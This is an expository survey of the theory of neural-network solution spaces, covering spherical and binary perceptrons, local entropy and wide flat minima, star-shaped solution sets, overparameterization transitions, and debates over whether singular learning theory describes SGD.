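Most neural networks have continuous weights, so it matters how much of the gap between typical solutions and the ones algorithms find comes from restricting weights to ±1. A ±1 weight can change only by flipping, which shifts the projections on all patterns at once, while a continuous weight can change by an arbitrarily small amount. A continuous solution that satisfies every constraint with some margin is therefore never strictly isolated, because all weight settings close enough to it are also solutions. Continuous solutions are also measured by volume instead of being counted.

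### A convex set of solutions

The spherical perceptron keeps the constraints of the asymmetric model but allows any real weights whose squares add up to N, so the possible weight vectors form a sphere of radius √N. Malatesta explains that at zero margin, each labeled pattern rules out half of this sphere. The solutions lie where the remaining half-spheres overlap. This region is convex, meaning that the shortest arc between any two solutions contains only solutions.

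When the margin κ is zero or more, the solution set is a single connected piece at every density. If we take a weighted average of two solutions, its projection on each pattern is the same average of their two projections, so it is still at least κ√N. The average is shorter than √N, but stretching it back to the sphere increases positive projections, so it still satisfies every constraint. The solution set shrinks as the number of patterns grows, and at zero margin it shrinks to a point at α = 2.

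Even so, a typical solution of this model differs from the best one. In the teacher–student problem at α = 1, the replica equations give an overlap of about 0.49 between a posterior draw and the teacher, which implies an error of 34%. The posterior average has an error of 25%. Because the solutions here form a convex set, this average is also a solution once rescaled, whereas with binary weights it was not a permitted setting. Chen and El Alaoui's result that gradient descent often generalizes better than a typical linear classifier also concerns a convex set of solutions, so neither gap is due to isolation.

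### Flatness as a volume

In their 2023 study of the spherical perceptron, Baldassi and colleagues define the distance between two settings as d = (1 − w·w̃/N)/2, which for binary weights is the fraction that differ. Local entropy is now the logarithm, per weight, of the volume of solutions at distance d from a reference w̃. With no constraints it equals

S_max(d) = ½ [1 + ln 2π + ln(1 − (1 − 2d)²)].

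S_max goes to minus infinity as the distance d goes to zero, because there is little room close to any point. A negative local entropy therefore no longer means that there are no solutions. The useful quantity is the gap g between S_max and the local entropy, because a fraction exp(−gN) of the settings at distance d are solutions. If g = 0.01 and N = 1,000, about one setting in 22,000 is a solution. A reference lies in a wide flat minimum if the gap stays close to zero over a considerable range of distances.

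As in the binary perceptron, a typical solution has some patterns very close to the boundary, so a random move over a small distance d reaches another solution with probability roughly exp(−cα√d N), for some constant c. This factor rules out nearby solutions when the weights are binary, but leaves a small but nonzero volume of them when the weights are continuous, so the typical solution is sharp but not isolated.

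### Negative margins

A negative κ makes the spherical problem nonconvex. The perceptron may misclassify a pattern as long as the projection is at least κ. Each pattern therefore excludes only a cap smaller than half the sphere, and the solution set is the part of the sphere outside all the caps. The average of two solutions may not be a solution, because stretching it back to the sphere makes its negative projections more negative and can push them below κ.

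For example, let κ = −0.5 and α = 1. Two typical solutions have an overlap of about 0.26, so the point halfway between them has a length of 0.79√N. Stretching it to length √N multiplies its projections by 1.26. A pattern with a projection of −0.45√N in both solutions satisfies its constraint at each end of the arc, but at the midpoint its projection is −0.57√N, which violates the constraint.

Baldassi and colleagues used the replica method to calculate that typical solutions of this model have a positive volume of other solutions at every distance, up to capacity. But the local entropy is lower around typical solutions than around solutions with larger margins, and at small distances it is highest around the solutions with the largest margin. They tested two of these local entropy curves experimentally at κ = −0.5 and α = 1. Simulated annealing, which fails on large binary perceptrons, found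 solutions whose local entropy matched the curve for typical solutions. Focusing belief propagation, which couples copies of the network to find dense regions, found solutions whose local entropy was at or slightly above the curve for the largest margin.

As the number of patterns grows, the region around the solutions with the largest margin appears to break up, as it does in the binary model. For κ = −0.5, the calculation puts this local entropy transition at α ≈ 4.2. The value is approximate because the calculation neglects some of the structure that replica theory predicts at high density. In the spherical perceptron with N = 1,000, focusing belief propagation and SGD both found solutions beyond this transition, seemingly up to capacity, whereas none of the algorithms tested on the binary perceptron got beyond the corresponding point. This is probably because even the solutions that remain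 after the region breaks up have neighbours, so a search can still move among them.

### Straight paths to a robust core

A solution can be surrounded by nearby solutions and still be cut off from more distant ones. In *The star-shaped space of solutions of the spherical negative perceptron*, Annesi, Lauditi and colleagues (2023) calculated the fraction of constraints violated along the shortest arc between two randomly drawn solutions, each with a chosen margin. Between two typical solutions, the arc always passes through weights that violate a positive fraction of the constraints. These violations disappear if both solutions have a somewhat larger margin.

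The margin required follows from the amount of stretching. Suppose that two solutions with margin k have overlap q. At the midpoint, no projection is below k√N before stretching, and the length is √((1 + q)/2) × √N. The arc is therefore free of errors if k is at least κ√((1 + q)/2). An average over a very large number of solutions has length √q × √N, so all possible mixtures are solutions if k is at least κ√q. For an arc between a typical solution and a more robust one, the condition is k ≥ κp, where p is the overlap of the two. With κ = −0.5 and α = 1, these formulas give:

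| Margin k | What straight paths do |
|---|---|
| −0.50 (typical solutions) | The path between two of them meets errors |
| −0.40 and above | Two solutions with the same margin are joined without errors |
| −0.30 and above | Every mixture of solutions with the same margin is a solution |
| −0.17 and above | Almost every typical solution can also be reached without errors |
| 0.47 | Largest margin available |

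A set is star-shaped if it contains at least one point that straight paths connect to all the others. Here, straight paths connect the solutions with margins above −0.17, which Annesi and colleagues call the kernel, to almost all the other solutions. Two typical solutions are therefore connected by a path through the kernel. This calculation is valid as long as replica symmetry holds, which it does at low density. In simulations, annealed solutions lost their straight paths to the kernel close to the density at which replica symmetry fails.

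Annesi and colleagues also ran SGD from random starting points with the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification, and stopped each run as soon as it fitted the data. At low density, the arcs connecting the resulting solutions to each other and to the core were already free of errors. When they instead started SGD from pairs of typical solutions found by annealing, the barrier between the two disappeared within a few epochs (passes through the training data), as both runs drifted inward.

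In the binary perceptron, no short series of weight flips leads from a typical solution to a dense region. In the star-shaped set, both belong to one connected region, and ordinary training moves from typical solutions to dense regions. This considerably weakens the contrast between equilibrium solutions and those that algorithms find, but the contrast remains because SGD returns solutions with larger average margins than typical ones, and these solutions occupy an exponentially small share of the volume. A posterior draw would therefore have the wrong distribution of margins for a network trained by SGD, even though it comes from the same connected set.

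The bias also depends on the algorithm. The classic perceptron rule adds a multiple of each violated pattern to the weights. With small enough steps, it returned solutions with many patterns right at the boundary, which makes them less robust than typical solutions. Straight paths from these solutions to the core disappeared at a lower density than those from typical solutions, while straight paths from SGD solutions persisted up to around the local entropy transition. An efficient algorithm can therefore find solutions that are either sharper or flatter than typical ones.

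### Wide flat minima in two-layer networks

Networks with a hidden layer are nonconvex even at zero margin. *Shaping the learning landscape in neural networks around wide flat minima* (Baldassi, Pittorino and Zecchina, 2019) studies the committee machine, which splits its N inputs into K equal groups. Each hidden unit outputs the sign of a weighted sum of one group, and the network outputs the majority vote. The weights are continuous, each unit's weight vector has a fixed length, and the labels are random.

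With three units, one solution may classify a pattern correctly through units 1 and 2, and another through units 2 and 3. Halfway between them, unit 2 is still right, but units 1 and 3 may both be wrong. In earlier replica calculations for K = 3, the solution set splits into separate clusters at α ≈ 1.76, while solutions exist up to α ≈ 3.02. For large K, the set splits at about α = 2.95, and the capacity grows in proportion to √(ln K).

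To find rare flat regions, Baldassi and colleagues considered many copies of the network, with the same overlap between every pair, and calculated the largest fraction of such arrangements in which every copy fits the data. In a wide flat minimum, the copies can spread out without making errors. With K = 3, the researchers found such minima at densities as high as 2.9, far into the clustered range and close to capacity. For large K, they found them at every finite density. In both cases, narrower minima also exist and are much more numerous.

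A parity machine, however, has no wide flat minima. It has the same hidden units but outputs the product of their signs instead of the majority. The corresponding calculation gives a fraction of 2^(−αN) at every distance, the same as for settings chosen at random, since each has an even chance of matching each label. The parity machine's output reverses whenever a single hidden unit changes sign, whereas a majority often stays the same.

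Baldassi and colleagues also cite related results for ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass on positive ones unchanged. These units too seem to draw learning towards wide flat minima. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it changes distances in weight space but not the function the network computes. Flatness therefore partly measures the scale of the weights unless the lengths of the weight vectors are fixed first, as in the committee machine.

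The researchers then compared four training methods and a variant on a committee machine with nine hidden units, 999 inputs and 1,000 random patterns. They estimated the volume of solutions around each result by belief propagation. From widest to narrowest, the methods were:

- focusing belief propagation;
- least-action learning with 20 coupled copies;
- SGD with the scale of the weights raised slowly;
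- SGD with the scale raised quickly;
- ordinary least-action learning.

Least-action learning corrects each error by adjusting the hidden unit that is easiest to fix. It was very fast and fitted more patterns than SGD could, but it ended in the narrowest minima, so fitting the data well does not guarantee a flat minimum in this model. Ranking the minima by the curvature of a smoothed version of the loss gave the same order of flatness.

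In a second test, a fully connected network with nine hidden units learned to tell dresses from coats in 500 images from Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of clothing pictures. Across 50 runs each of SGD and least-action learning, in two versions apiece, solutions in wider minima tended to make fewer errors on new images. All of these solutions came from learning algorithms and none were drawn from the uniform measure, so we cannot infer from this test how well a typical solution of that network generalizes.

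### Two transitions as parameters are added

So far, α has grown as patterns were added. One can also keep the data fixed and enlarge the network. *Learning through atypical phase transitions in overparameterized neural networks* (Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues, 2022) does this in a model with one trained layer. A teacher perceptron with D binary weights labels P random patterns of D entries each. A fixed layer of random weights turns each pattern into N new entries, each the sign of a random combination of the original D. The student receives only these new entries and learns N weights on them, which are again binary in the exact calculation. With P and D fixed, increasing N lowers α = P/N.

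The first transition is the interpolation threshold, where solutions start to exist. Just past it, typical solutions are isolated, and the ones with the largest margin lie in separate balls of limited size. The second is the local entropy transition, where dense regions that extend over large distances suddenly appear. For P/D = 2, the replica calculation puts the first transition at α ≈ 1.045 and the second at α ≈ 0.906. With 2,000 patterns of 1,000 entries each, solutions start to exist when the student has about 1,914 weights, and the dense regions appear at about 2,208, or 15% more.

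Adding still more weights enlarges these regions, but the isolated solutions remain exponentially more numerous at every size. In this model, even a very large network does not become effectively convex, and most of its solutions lie outside wide minima.

Baldassi and colleagues tested four algorithms with D = 201 and P/D = 3: annealing, focusing belief propagation, SBPI and BinaryNet, a version of SGD for binary weights. None of them found solutions between the two transitions. Zecchina and Perrupato, reviewing this work in 2026, still describe the difficulty of finding solutions in that range as a conjecture.

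In much larger networks, at α = 0.05, annealing did find solutions, which allowed a direct comparison of generalization. Their error matched the theory for typical solutions, and the other three algorithms generalized much better. Annealing succeeded only because the networks were still small. With 603 patterns and 12,060 weights, the one-flip estimate suggests that a typical solution still has a hundred or more other solutions one flip away. When the researchers increased the size at fixed ratios, annealing stopped finding solutions.

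The posterior's majority vote is guaranteed to be the best rule only if the student's prior describes how the teacher arose. In this model, the prior is wrong because the student has different inputs and a different number of weights from the teacher. In sufficiently large networks, averaging over only the atypical solutions with a certain positive margin generalizes better than the full Bayesian average over all solutions.

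For continuous weights, the evidence is numerical. Baldassi and colleagues trained a committee machine with nine hidden units on 10,005 patterns, generated in the same way from 2,001 original entries. SGD and focusing belief propagation began to solve at least half of the problems at about 3,600 weights. At that size, SGD solutions from different starting points had an overlap well below 1. In a convex problem, the solution set would have shrunk almost to a point at the threshold, so the overlap would have been close to 1. The researchers infer that solutions already existed in smaller networks, where the algorithms could not find them. As the network grew, the solutions became flatter and their error on new patterns fell. This fits the account of two transitions, but the experiment didn't locate the first one or sample typical solutions.

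### Isolated, sharper, or worse at generalizing

In models with continuous weights, typical solutions do not necessarily have all three of the properties that the literature often treats as occurring together: being isolated, being sharper than the solutions that algorithms find, and generalizing worse.

| Model | Isolated? | Sharper than solutions with the largest margin? | Generalize worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
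| Asymmetric binary perceptron | Yes, proved | Yes | Yes, than solutions in dense regions |
| Binary weights on random features | Yes, by replica calculation | Yes | Yes, than the outputs of three algorithms |
| Spherical perceptron, margin zero or more | No, the set is convex | Yes | Yes, than the posterior average |
| Spherical perceptron, negative margin | No, by replica calculation | Yes | Yes, in simulations |
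| Committee machine, continuous weights | Not strictly, but clusters form | Yes, by replica calculation | Not tested directly |

Isolation is the least general of the three, but it matters most for search. It prevents local algorithms from reaching typical solutions of a large binary perceptron, whereas annealing reaches typical solutions of the negative-margin perceptron at low density.

Typical solutions are still sharp in all five models, because the constraints leave some patterns close to the boundary, whatever kind of weights the model has. They are sharper than the solutions with the largest margin. In the negative-margin perceptron, they are also sharper than the solutions SGD finds, but flatter than those the perceptron rule finds with small steps.

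To test the claim about generalization in the negative-margin perceptron, Baldassi and colleagues used a teacher with zero margin to label the data, trained students to satisfy only a negative margin, and tested them at zero margin. The training constraints were so loose that they carried little information about the teacher. Focusing belief propagation still generalized well, even at very negative margins, because it settled deep inside the flat region. Results for SGD and annealing depended on details such as the scale of the loss and the cooling schedule. Students that satisfied the same constraints on the same data could therefore differ considerably in their error on new patterns, even in a model without isolated solutions.

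## What posterior asymptotics assume and predict

Singular learning theory describes how the posterior of a model with continuous weights changes as the amount of data grows. Sumio Watanabe developed it with students and collaborators over about two decades. Daniel Murfet, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, applies the theory to deep learning. In Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, he explains that classical statistics assumes any change to the weights changes the model's predictions. Under that assumption, the posterior ends up as a narrow Gaussian around the best weights. Neural networks violate this assumption. For example, rescaling the weights of a ReLU unit can leave the network's function unchanged. Such models are called singular.

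### From volume to free energy

Let L(w) be the expected loss of the weights w on a new sample, where the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct outcome. Let L₀ be the lowest value that L can take. The excess loss of w is L(w) − L₀. Now let V(ε) be the fraction of the prior with excess loss below ε. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ,

sometimes with an extra factor that is a power of ln(1/ε). The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold. A small λ means that plenty of volume remains even at a very strict tolerance. Here are four cases with two weights, a and b, each spread evenly between −1 and 1:

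| Excess loss | V(ε), up to a constant | λ |
|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | ε | 1 |
| a² | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| a²b² | ε^(1/2) × ln(1/ε) | 1/2 |
| a⁴ | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |

When the excess loss is a sum of squared weights, each of those weights contributes 1/2 to λ, and a weight with no effect contributes nothing. Murfet's example has ten weights and an excess loss that is a sum of eight squares, so λ = 4. In a classical model every direction affects the loss, so λ is half the number of weights. The case a²b² is the smallest singular network, a single linear unit with input weight a and output weight b that learns to output zero. Its best weights form two lines, and the singularity is the point where they cross.

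The posterior after n samples has the normalizing constant

Z = ∫ exp(−n L(w)) × prior(w) dw,

if we replace the training loss by its expected value. A setting with excess loss far above 1/n contributes almost nothing to this integral beyond the common factor exp(−nL₀), and one with excess loss far below 1/n contributes its full prior weight. So Z is roughly exp(−nL₀) × V(1/n), and the free energy, −ln Z, is

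F ≈ n L₀ + λ ln n + smaller terms.

Watanabe proved that the same expansion holds for the actual training loss, with the training loss of the best weights in place of L₀. His proof assumes independent samples and a likelihood that is analytic in the weights, which roughly means that a power series describes it near every point. The smaller terms include a multiple of ln ln n, which comes from the logarithmic factor in V, and terms that stay bounded as n grows.

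We can apply the expansion to separate regions of weight space, each with its own lowest loss and λ. The posterior concentrates on the region with the lowest free energy. Suppose one region has λ = 4 and another has λ = 5 but a loss lower by 0.01. The lower loss reduces the second region's free energy by 0.01n relative to the first, while the higher λ raises it by ln n, so the posterior shifts to the second region at about 650 samples if the smaller terms are equal. More generally, Murfet states that for sufficiently large n, such a shift to a lower loss requires little more than a higher local learning coefficient in the new region.

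The expansion also predicts how well the posterior generalizes. One more sample raises the free energy by about L₀ + λ/n, so the excess loss of the posterior's averaged prediction falls like λ/n. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, points out that people training networks seldom average over a posterior; they usually run SGD and keep one setting of the weights.

### A fixed network and ever more data

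In this expansion the number of weights stays fixed while n goes to infinity. In the perceptron results, the numbers of samples and weights grow together at a fixed ratio. The two limits can give very different answers, even for the same network.

In the spherical perceptron with N continuous weights and a noiseless teacher, a student at angle θ from the teacher mislabels a fraction θ/π of new patterns. The share of the sphere within angle θ of the teacher shrinks like θ^(N−1), so λ = N − 1. (Noiseless labels violate Watanabe's smoothness condition, but the volume calculation still works.) With 1,000 weights and 10,000 patterns, λ ln n is about 9,200. But the share of the sphere that fits all the patterns, averaged over data sets, is about exp(−2,200), so the terms that the asymptotic formula treats as smaller total about −7,000.

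When there are many patterns per weight, the free energy is close to N ln(n/N) plus a multiple of N. The logarithmic term equals N ln n minus N ln N. If N is fixed, N ln N is constant and becomes negligible as n grows, but if n/N is fixed, the two parts grow together and mostly cancel.

Binary weights make the problem worse. A network with N binary weights has only 2^N settings, so there is a smallest positive excess loss. Below that value V(ε) stops shrinking, so λ is zero. The expansion then reduces to nL₀ plus a constant that depends only on the prior weight of the best settings. Whether near-optimal settings are isolated or crowded together affects only terms that the expansion leaves out. In the storage problem no setting is best, because new labels are coin flips and every setting gets half of them wrong.

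In the teacher–student problem, the isolated and dense solutions no longer coexist by the time the data are plentiful. The replica method predicts that only the teacher fits the data above α ≈ 1.25 patterns per weight, or around 12,500 patterns for 10,000 weights. Directly counting the expected number of other solutions gives a simpler but weaker bound of about 1.45. Once only the teacher fits, any algorithm that fits all the data must return it, and so must a posterior draw. The perceptron theorems and Watanabe's expansion are both correct, but they apply to different stages of learning.

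### How large a difference in λ would have to be

Large networks may never have enough training data for the λ ln n term to dominate. Suppose a network has a million weights and, at equal loss, one group of solutions has 0.01 nats more entropy per weight than another. The total gap is 10,000 nats, which multiplies the first group's posterior mass relative to the second's by e^10,000. A smaller λ could offset this, but with a billion samples ln n is only 20.7, so the second group's λ would have to be lower by about 480.

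In a classical model with a million weights, λ is 500,000, so 480 is only about a tenth of one percent of it. If λ grows with the size of the network, differences in λ can grow too. The calculation therefore doesn't refute anything by itself, but it does mean that we can't drop the entropy terms just because n is in the billions.

How fast λ grows depends on the architecture. *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (2026) derives an upper bound on λ for networks with one wide hidden layer. For one input, one output and H hidden units, the bound is √(H/2). Such a network with a million weights has half a million hidden units, so its λ is at most about 500, and two groups of its solutions could hardly differ by 480. With D inputs, the bound grows like H^(D/(D+1)), which is almost proportional to H when D is large, so a difference of 480 may be small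 for those networks.

### The argument against describing SGD with a posterior

The perceptron results suggest a general argument against Bayesian accounts of training:

1. A draw from the posterior is almost always a typical solution.
2. Typical solutions are isolated, or at least differ clearly from the ones that efficient algorithms return.
3. SGD is like those algorithms and returns atypical solutions.
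4. The deep networks that people train resemble the binary perceptron in these respects.
5. Singular learning theory can describe the outcome of SGD only if that outcome looks like a draw from the posterior.

It would follow that singular learning theory does not describe the outcome of SGD.

Posterior draws are typical by definition, but only of the posterior they are drawn from. The isolation theorems concern the uniform measure over solutions. A logistic likelihood gives more weight to solutions with larger margins, and this effect can be as large as an entropy gap. In a network with a million weights and 500,000 patterns, an average log-likelihood advantage of 0.02 per pattern adds up to 10,000, which equals the gap in the example above. A solution that is exponentially rare under the uniform measure can therefore be typical under a different posterior.

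Typical solutions are provably isolated in binary perceptrons, but they are not isolated when the weights are continuous. The weaker claim that typical solutions differ from those that algorithms return still holds in several continuous-weight models, including the negative-margin perceptron.

The evidence for SGD comes from experiments, because the theorems cover stable algorithms and algorithms that set the weights one at a time, and long runs of SGD may be neither. The experiments also show that efficient algorithms do not always find solutions that are flatter than typical ones, since the perceptron rule with small steps ends at sharper ones.

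The step from perceptrons to deep networks has the least support. The theorems assume independent random patterns, one neuron and, mostly, random labels. Photographs and text are highly structured, and a deep network can represent the same function in many ways. Typical solutions of such a network might already generalize well and resemble trained ones. Settling this requires comparing trained networks with posterior draws.

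The last premise is false as it stands, because singular learning theory makes two different kinds of claim about trained networks.

### Where the mass lies and what surrounds the trained weights

The global claim is that SGD tends to end where the posterior has most of its mass. If this were true, comparing the free energies of two regions would predict which one training reaches. A similar claim is provably false for the uniform measure on solutions of the asymmetric binary perceptron at low density, where Jo and Lee's online algorithm reliably finds solutions outside the isolated majority. This result does not cover SGD, but it rules out any general principle that successful learning ends where most of the mass is.

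The local claim concerns only the neighbourhood of w*, the weights that training returned. The local learning coefficient uses the same volume as before, but counts only weights in a small ball around w* and measures loss relative to the loss at w*. The definition doesn't require a posterior draw ever to land in that ball, so one can compute the coefficient at a solution whose region holds a fraction exp(−10,000) of the posterior. Local entropy, from the perceptron literature, also describes the surroundings of a chosen point, whether or not that point is typical.

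The local claim still needs an argument about SGD. The volume around w* matters for training only if the algorithm moves around within it, or if the volume tracks something else of interest, such as how complicated the learned function is. Hennick and De Baerdemacker give one such argument by modelling late training as diffusion through a porous material. They find that, under reasonable settings, the local steady state of SGD, if one exists, is effectively a tempered posterior. Such a result does not explain why training reached this region rather than another.

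Supporters of the theory make much the same distinction. Liam Carroll, who wrote an introduction to it, defends Watanabe's results about Bayesian generalization as indisputable but calls their relation to the dynamics of SGD "certainly an open question". Murfet told Filan that no rigorous argument connects the way a posterior shifts as samples arrive to the way a network changes during training. One can only assume that the two processes are similar and then check. In language models with about three million parameters, Murfet and colleagues found four or five stages of training, mostly invisible in the loss curve, which is what one would hope to see if the processes are similar. However, other researchers had already described learning in stages without this theory, so the finding is only modest support for it.

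### Vaintrob's criticism

The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob accepts Bayesian learning as a model but objects to the fixed-size limit. In the October 2025 essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he agrees that for any fixed network, Watanabe's prediction becomes exact once n is large enough. But he argues that n may have to be exponentially large in some power of the number of weights, which no real training run reaches.

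A second complaint is that singularities are fragile. If the excess loss is a², the weight b is free and λ = 1/2. If we add 0.000001 × b², the model is strictly speaking no longer singular, and λ = 1. Almost any imperfection in the fit between architecture and data will add terms like this, so the true limit would usually be the classical one, apart from exact symmetries such as the rescaling of ReLU weights.

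In the first of Vaintrob's two examples, a network learns modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock (on a twelve-hour dial, 9 + 5 = 2). Physicists have analysed this problem with mean field theory, an approximation for networks with many neurons, and confirmed the predictions by sampling. To a first approximation, each neuron draws its input weights independently from one fixed distribution, and the outputs are correct because the errors of many neurons average out. The free energy is then the number of neurons times an amount per neuron, and it does not come from a small neighbourhood of a singularity. The amount per neuron comes from an integral over the distribution and need not be a rational number, whereas Watanabe's λ always is. In an idealized version, the approximation holds until n is exponential in the number of neurons.

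The second example is a two-layer linear network that must reproduce a target matrix as a product of two others. This resembles LoRA, a common way of approximating a large weight matrix by a product of smaller ones. The posterior depends only on the target matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in different directions. If some of them are exactly zero and the rest are well away from zero, the theory gives the correct free energy once n greatly exceeds the inverse square of the smallest nonzero singular value.

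In trained networks, most of the singular values roughly follow a power law, with the i-th proportional to i^(−a) for a between about 0.3 and 0.5. If a = 0.4 and the largest value is 1, the thousandth value and the next are both 0.063 to three decimal places. By the inverse-square rule, the thousandth starts to matter at about 251.2 samples and the next at about 251.4, so there is no sample size at which one can treat the first thousand values as large and the rest as zero. Vaintrob reports that the theory then gets even the power law of the free energy wrong. The essay omits most of the calculation behind this claim, and Vaintrob concedes that the important contribution might come from singular values that do not follow the power law, or that LoRA might be a poor model of learning in general.

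### A disputed example and the replies

Vaintrob (2026), in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, tries to make the case with a network that is exactly singular. It has one input x, 128 hidden units and the output

f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + … + a₁₂₈ tanh(b₁₂₈x),

and it has to learn the zero function. For Gaussian inputs, one can split f into components of increasing degree k, much as one splits a sound into frequencies. If the b's are no larger than 1, the squared size of component k falls off roughly like exp(−π√k). With n samples, only components above about 1/n are noticeable, and there are very few of these. Since tanh is odd, the even components vanish. At a billion samples about 22 components remain, and each adds at most 1/2 to the effective λ, the rate at which the volume shrinks at a tolerance of 1/n.

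By the count above, the effective λ of this network could not reach 64 before about 6 × 10^21 samples. Vaintrob incorrectly gave 64 as the limiting λ. Ben Gerraty, a doctoral student at Melbourne working on the theory, objected that the true value is much lower, and Watanabe wrote to Vaintrob with the same correction. Vaintrob accepted it in the comments on *Learning zero and what SLT gets wrong about it* but held that the main point stands.

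A short calculation shows how much of it does. The network can reduce its loss by shrinking all the b's together. If they shrink like ε^s, this costs a factor of ε^(128s) in volume, but component k shrinks by a factor of ε^(sk), so all components above k = 1/(2s) become negligible without any further constraint. The remaining ones each need a constraint on the a's. The cheapest combination has s = 1/46 and a total exponent of about 5.7, so λ is at most 5.7. (The general bound √(H/2) gives 8.)

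With this value, the count of components allows the effective λ to reach its limit of 5.7 after a few million samples. However, the effective λ can pass through that number long before the network is near the singularity. At ε = 10^(−9), the factor ε^(1/46) is still 0.64, so the b's have barely begun to shrink. At realistic sample sizes, the volume depends mainly on the number of noticeable components, as Vaintrob argued, and little on the point where all the b's vanish. In Vaintrob's sampling experiment, the effective λ grew like (ln n)² over the range tested, as the count suggests, though Vaintrob warns that such sampling is delicate.

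Gerraty also disputed that the example generalizes. A two-layer linear network with one input and one output computes f(x) = (a·b)x, and its excess loss is proportional to (a·b)². λ is 1/2 at any width, and there is only one component. Gerraty cited a similar result for linear networks with a softmax output. Making such a network wider does not postpone the limit as Vaintrob describes. Vaintrob agreed about linear networks and had already exempted some highly symmetric tasks on them, along with models of around 20 parameters, but neither exemption covers a large nonlinear network.

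The best general reply is that an asymptotic formula may work even if no one has yet proved that it should. Murfet grants that the terms left out of the expansion could make its predictions wrong even in toy systems, and treats whether they do as an empirical question. In a toy model of superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions, researchers have compared local learning coefficients and found evidence that the posterior shifts as predicted. Murfet says it is unsettled whether such shifts are relevant to large models.

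Even if exact singularities are fragile, a region can look singular over a wide range of sample sizes, because differences in loss far below 1/n hardly affect the posterior. In the example with excess loss a² + 0.000001 × b², the second term never exceeds one in a million. With far fewer than a million samples, the data barely constrain b and the effective λ is 1/2, but with far more samples it rises to the classical value of 1.

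This reply requires giving up the limit, and it supports only the effective λ, which researchers estimate by sampling around trained weights and usually write as λ̂. Vaintrob accepts λ̂ as a sound thermodynamic measurement, related to the volume of a low-loss region at a chosen tolerance. But its value changes with the tolerance, so a reported λ̂ means little without the sample size or temperature.

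## Posteriors reweighted toward the solutions algorithms find

When every solution counts equally, almost all solutions of the binary perceptron are isolated. A Gibbs measure with a different energy could put nearly all its probability on the solutions that algorithms return. Such a measure always exists, because if an algorithm returns each setting w with probability p(w), then the energy −ln p(w) at β = 1 reproduces p exactly. But computing this energy requires already knowing p. A reweighted measure explains the outcome of training only if its energy, temperature and other parameters follow from the model, the data and the training procedure, and are fixed before anyone looks at the trained weights.

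Gong and Li showed that solutions with exponentially many others nearby make up an exponentially small fraction of the total. For these solutions to outweigh the isolated majority, the reweighting must give them an advantage in log-probability that grows in proportion to N.

### Raising the temperature

The simplest change is to keep the error count as the energy and raise the temperature. This doesn't help in the symmetric perceptron, if Aubin and colleagues are right that its typical draws stay frozen at every finite temperature. In their pair count, a single term makes the slope infinite at distance zero. Apart from a change in normalization, a positive temperature only multiplies this term by (1 − exp(−β))². The factor is 0.98 at β = 4.6 and 0.40 at β = 1, and reaches zero only at β = 0, where the data have no effect.

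The one-flip calculation shows why. With κ = 1, 10,000 weights and 5,000 Gaussian patterns as before, but now at β = 1, a typical draw violates about 730 constraints. The density of projections just outside the allowed interval is exp(−1), or 37%, of the density just inside, so when a weight flips, more projections leave the interval than enter it. On average, a flip breaks 24 constraints and repairs 9, which adds 15 errors. Only about 40 of the 10,000 possible flips leave the error count no higher. With a million weights and the same ratio of patterns to weights, there would almost certainly be no such flip.

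This argument assumes that data planted around a setting resemble random data at positive temperature too, which Aubin and colleagues did not prove.

### Changing the loss

The error count treats a pattern that is barely correct the same as one that is correct by a wide margin. Cross-entropy does not. Let x be a pattern's projection times its label, divided by √N, so that x is positive when the pattern is correct. In their 2019 study of wide flat minima, Baldassi and colleagues used a loss per pattern equivalent to

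f(x) = ln(1 + exp(−2gx)) / (2g).

Binary weights have a fixed size, so a separate number, g, has to set the scale. Doubling g has the same effect as doubling every weight. The corresponding logistic likelihood of a label is 1/(1 + exp(−2gx)).

In an invented example with 10,000 weights and 5,000 patterns, solutions A and B both classify every pattern correctly. In A, half the patterns have x = 0.1 and half have x = 1.5. In B, half have x = 0.4 and half have x = 1.2. The average is 0.8 in both cases, but B has no patterns very close to the boundary. Suppose also that there are e^500 solutions like A for every one like B, an entropy gap of 0.05 per weight. The posterior then depends on the scale:

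| Scale g | Log-likelihood advantage of one B over one A | Group with more posterior weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | A, by a factor of e^492 |
| 1 | 472 | A, by a factor of e^28 |
| 5 | 738 | B, by a factor of e^238 |
| 50 | 0.1 | A, by a factor of e^500 |

At small g, the loss is nearly linear in x, so only the average of x matters, and it is the same for A and B. At large g, both fit the data with almost no loss, so the more numerous solutions dominate. The rarer solutions dominate only at intermediate g.

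Baldassi and colleagues found a similar dependence when they used the replica method to study the binary settings with the lowest cross-entropy on random labels. Up to fairly high densities, these minimizers make almost no training errors. At α = 0.4 with g = 1 or 2, the local entropy around them is close to its maximum at small distances, so they lie in dense regions. As g goes to infinity, isolated solutions dominate again. At α = 0.6, the minimizers for g = 1 still have no solutions very close to them, and dense surroundings appear only at larger g, such as g = 3.

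The effect is large. At α = 0.4 and a distance of 2% of the weights, the best value of g is between 3.5 and 5. The local entropy there is about 0.0012 below its maximum of 0.098, compared with about 0.054 below in the limit of large g. In a network with 10,000 weights, around six in a million of the settings 200 flips away would be solutions at the best g, while the fraction in the limit of large g would be about 10^(−235).

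The loss also affects the search. Simulated annealing worked up to fairly high densities when it minimized cross-entropy instead of the error count, and it did only slightly worse than a comparable search based on local entropy.

### Minimizers, posterior draws and the final scale

Minimizing the cross-entropy is different from sampling the Bayesian posterior. With f as the energy, the logistic posterior under a uniform prior has β = 2g, whereas the minimizers correspond to infinite β. At fixed g, a posterior draw misclassifies a positive fraction of the training patterns, because errors have finite loss and therefore nonzero probability. So a draw usually isn't a solution, even when the minimizers are.

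*Generative diffusion for perceptron problems* (2025) studies a sampler that gradually turns noise into a draw from a target measure. For the binary perceptron, it always fails to sample uniformly from the solutions. This agrees with El Alaoui and Gamarnik's theorem on stable algorithms, which they say include diffusion samplers. The sampler works for a measure that includes a cross-entropy term but does not strictly enforce every constraint. The paper leaves open whether any measure confined to solutions can be sampled efficiently.

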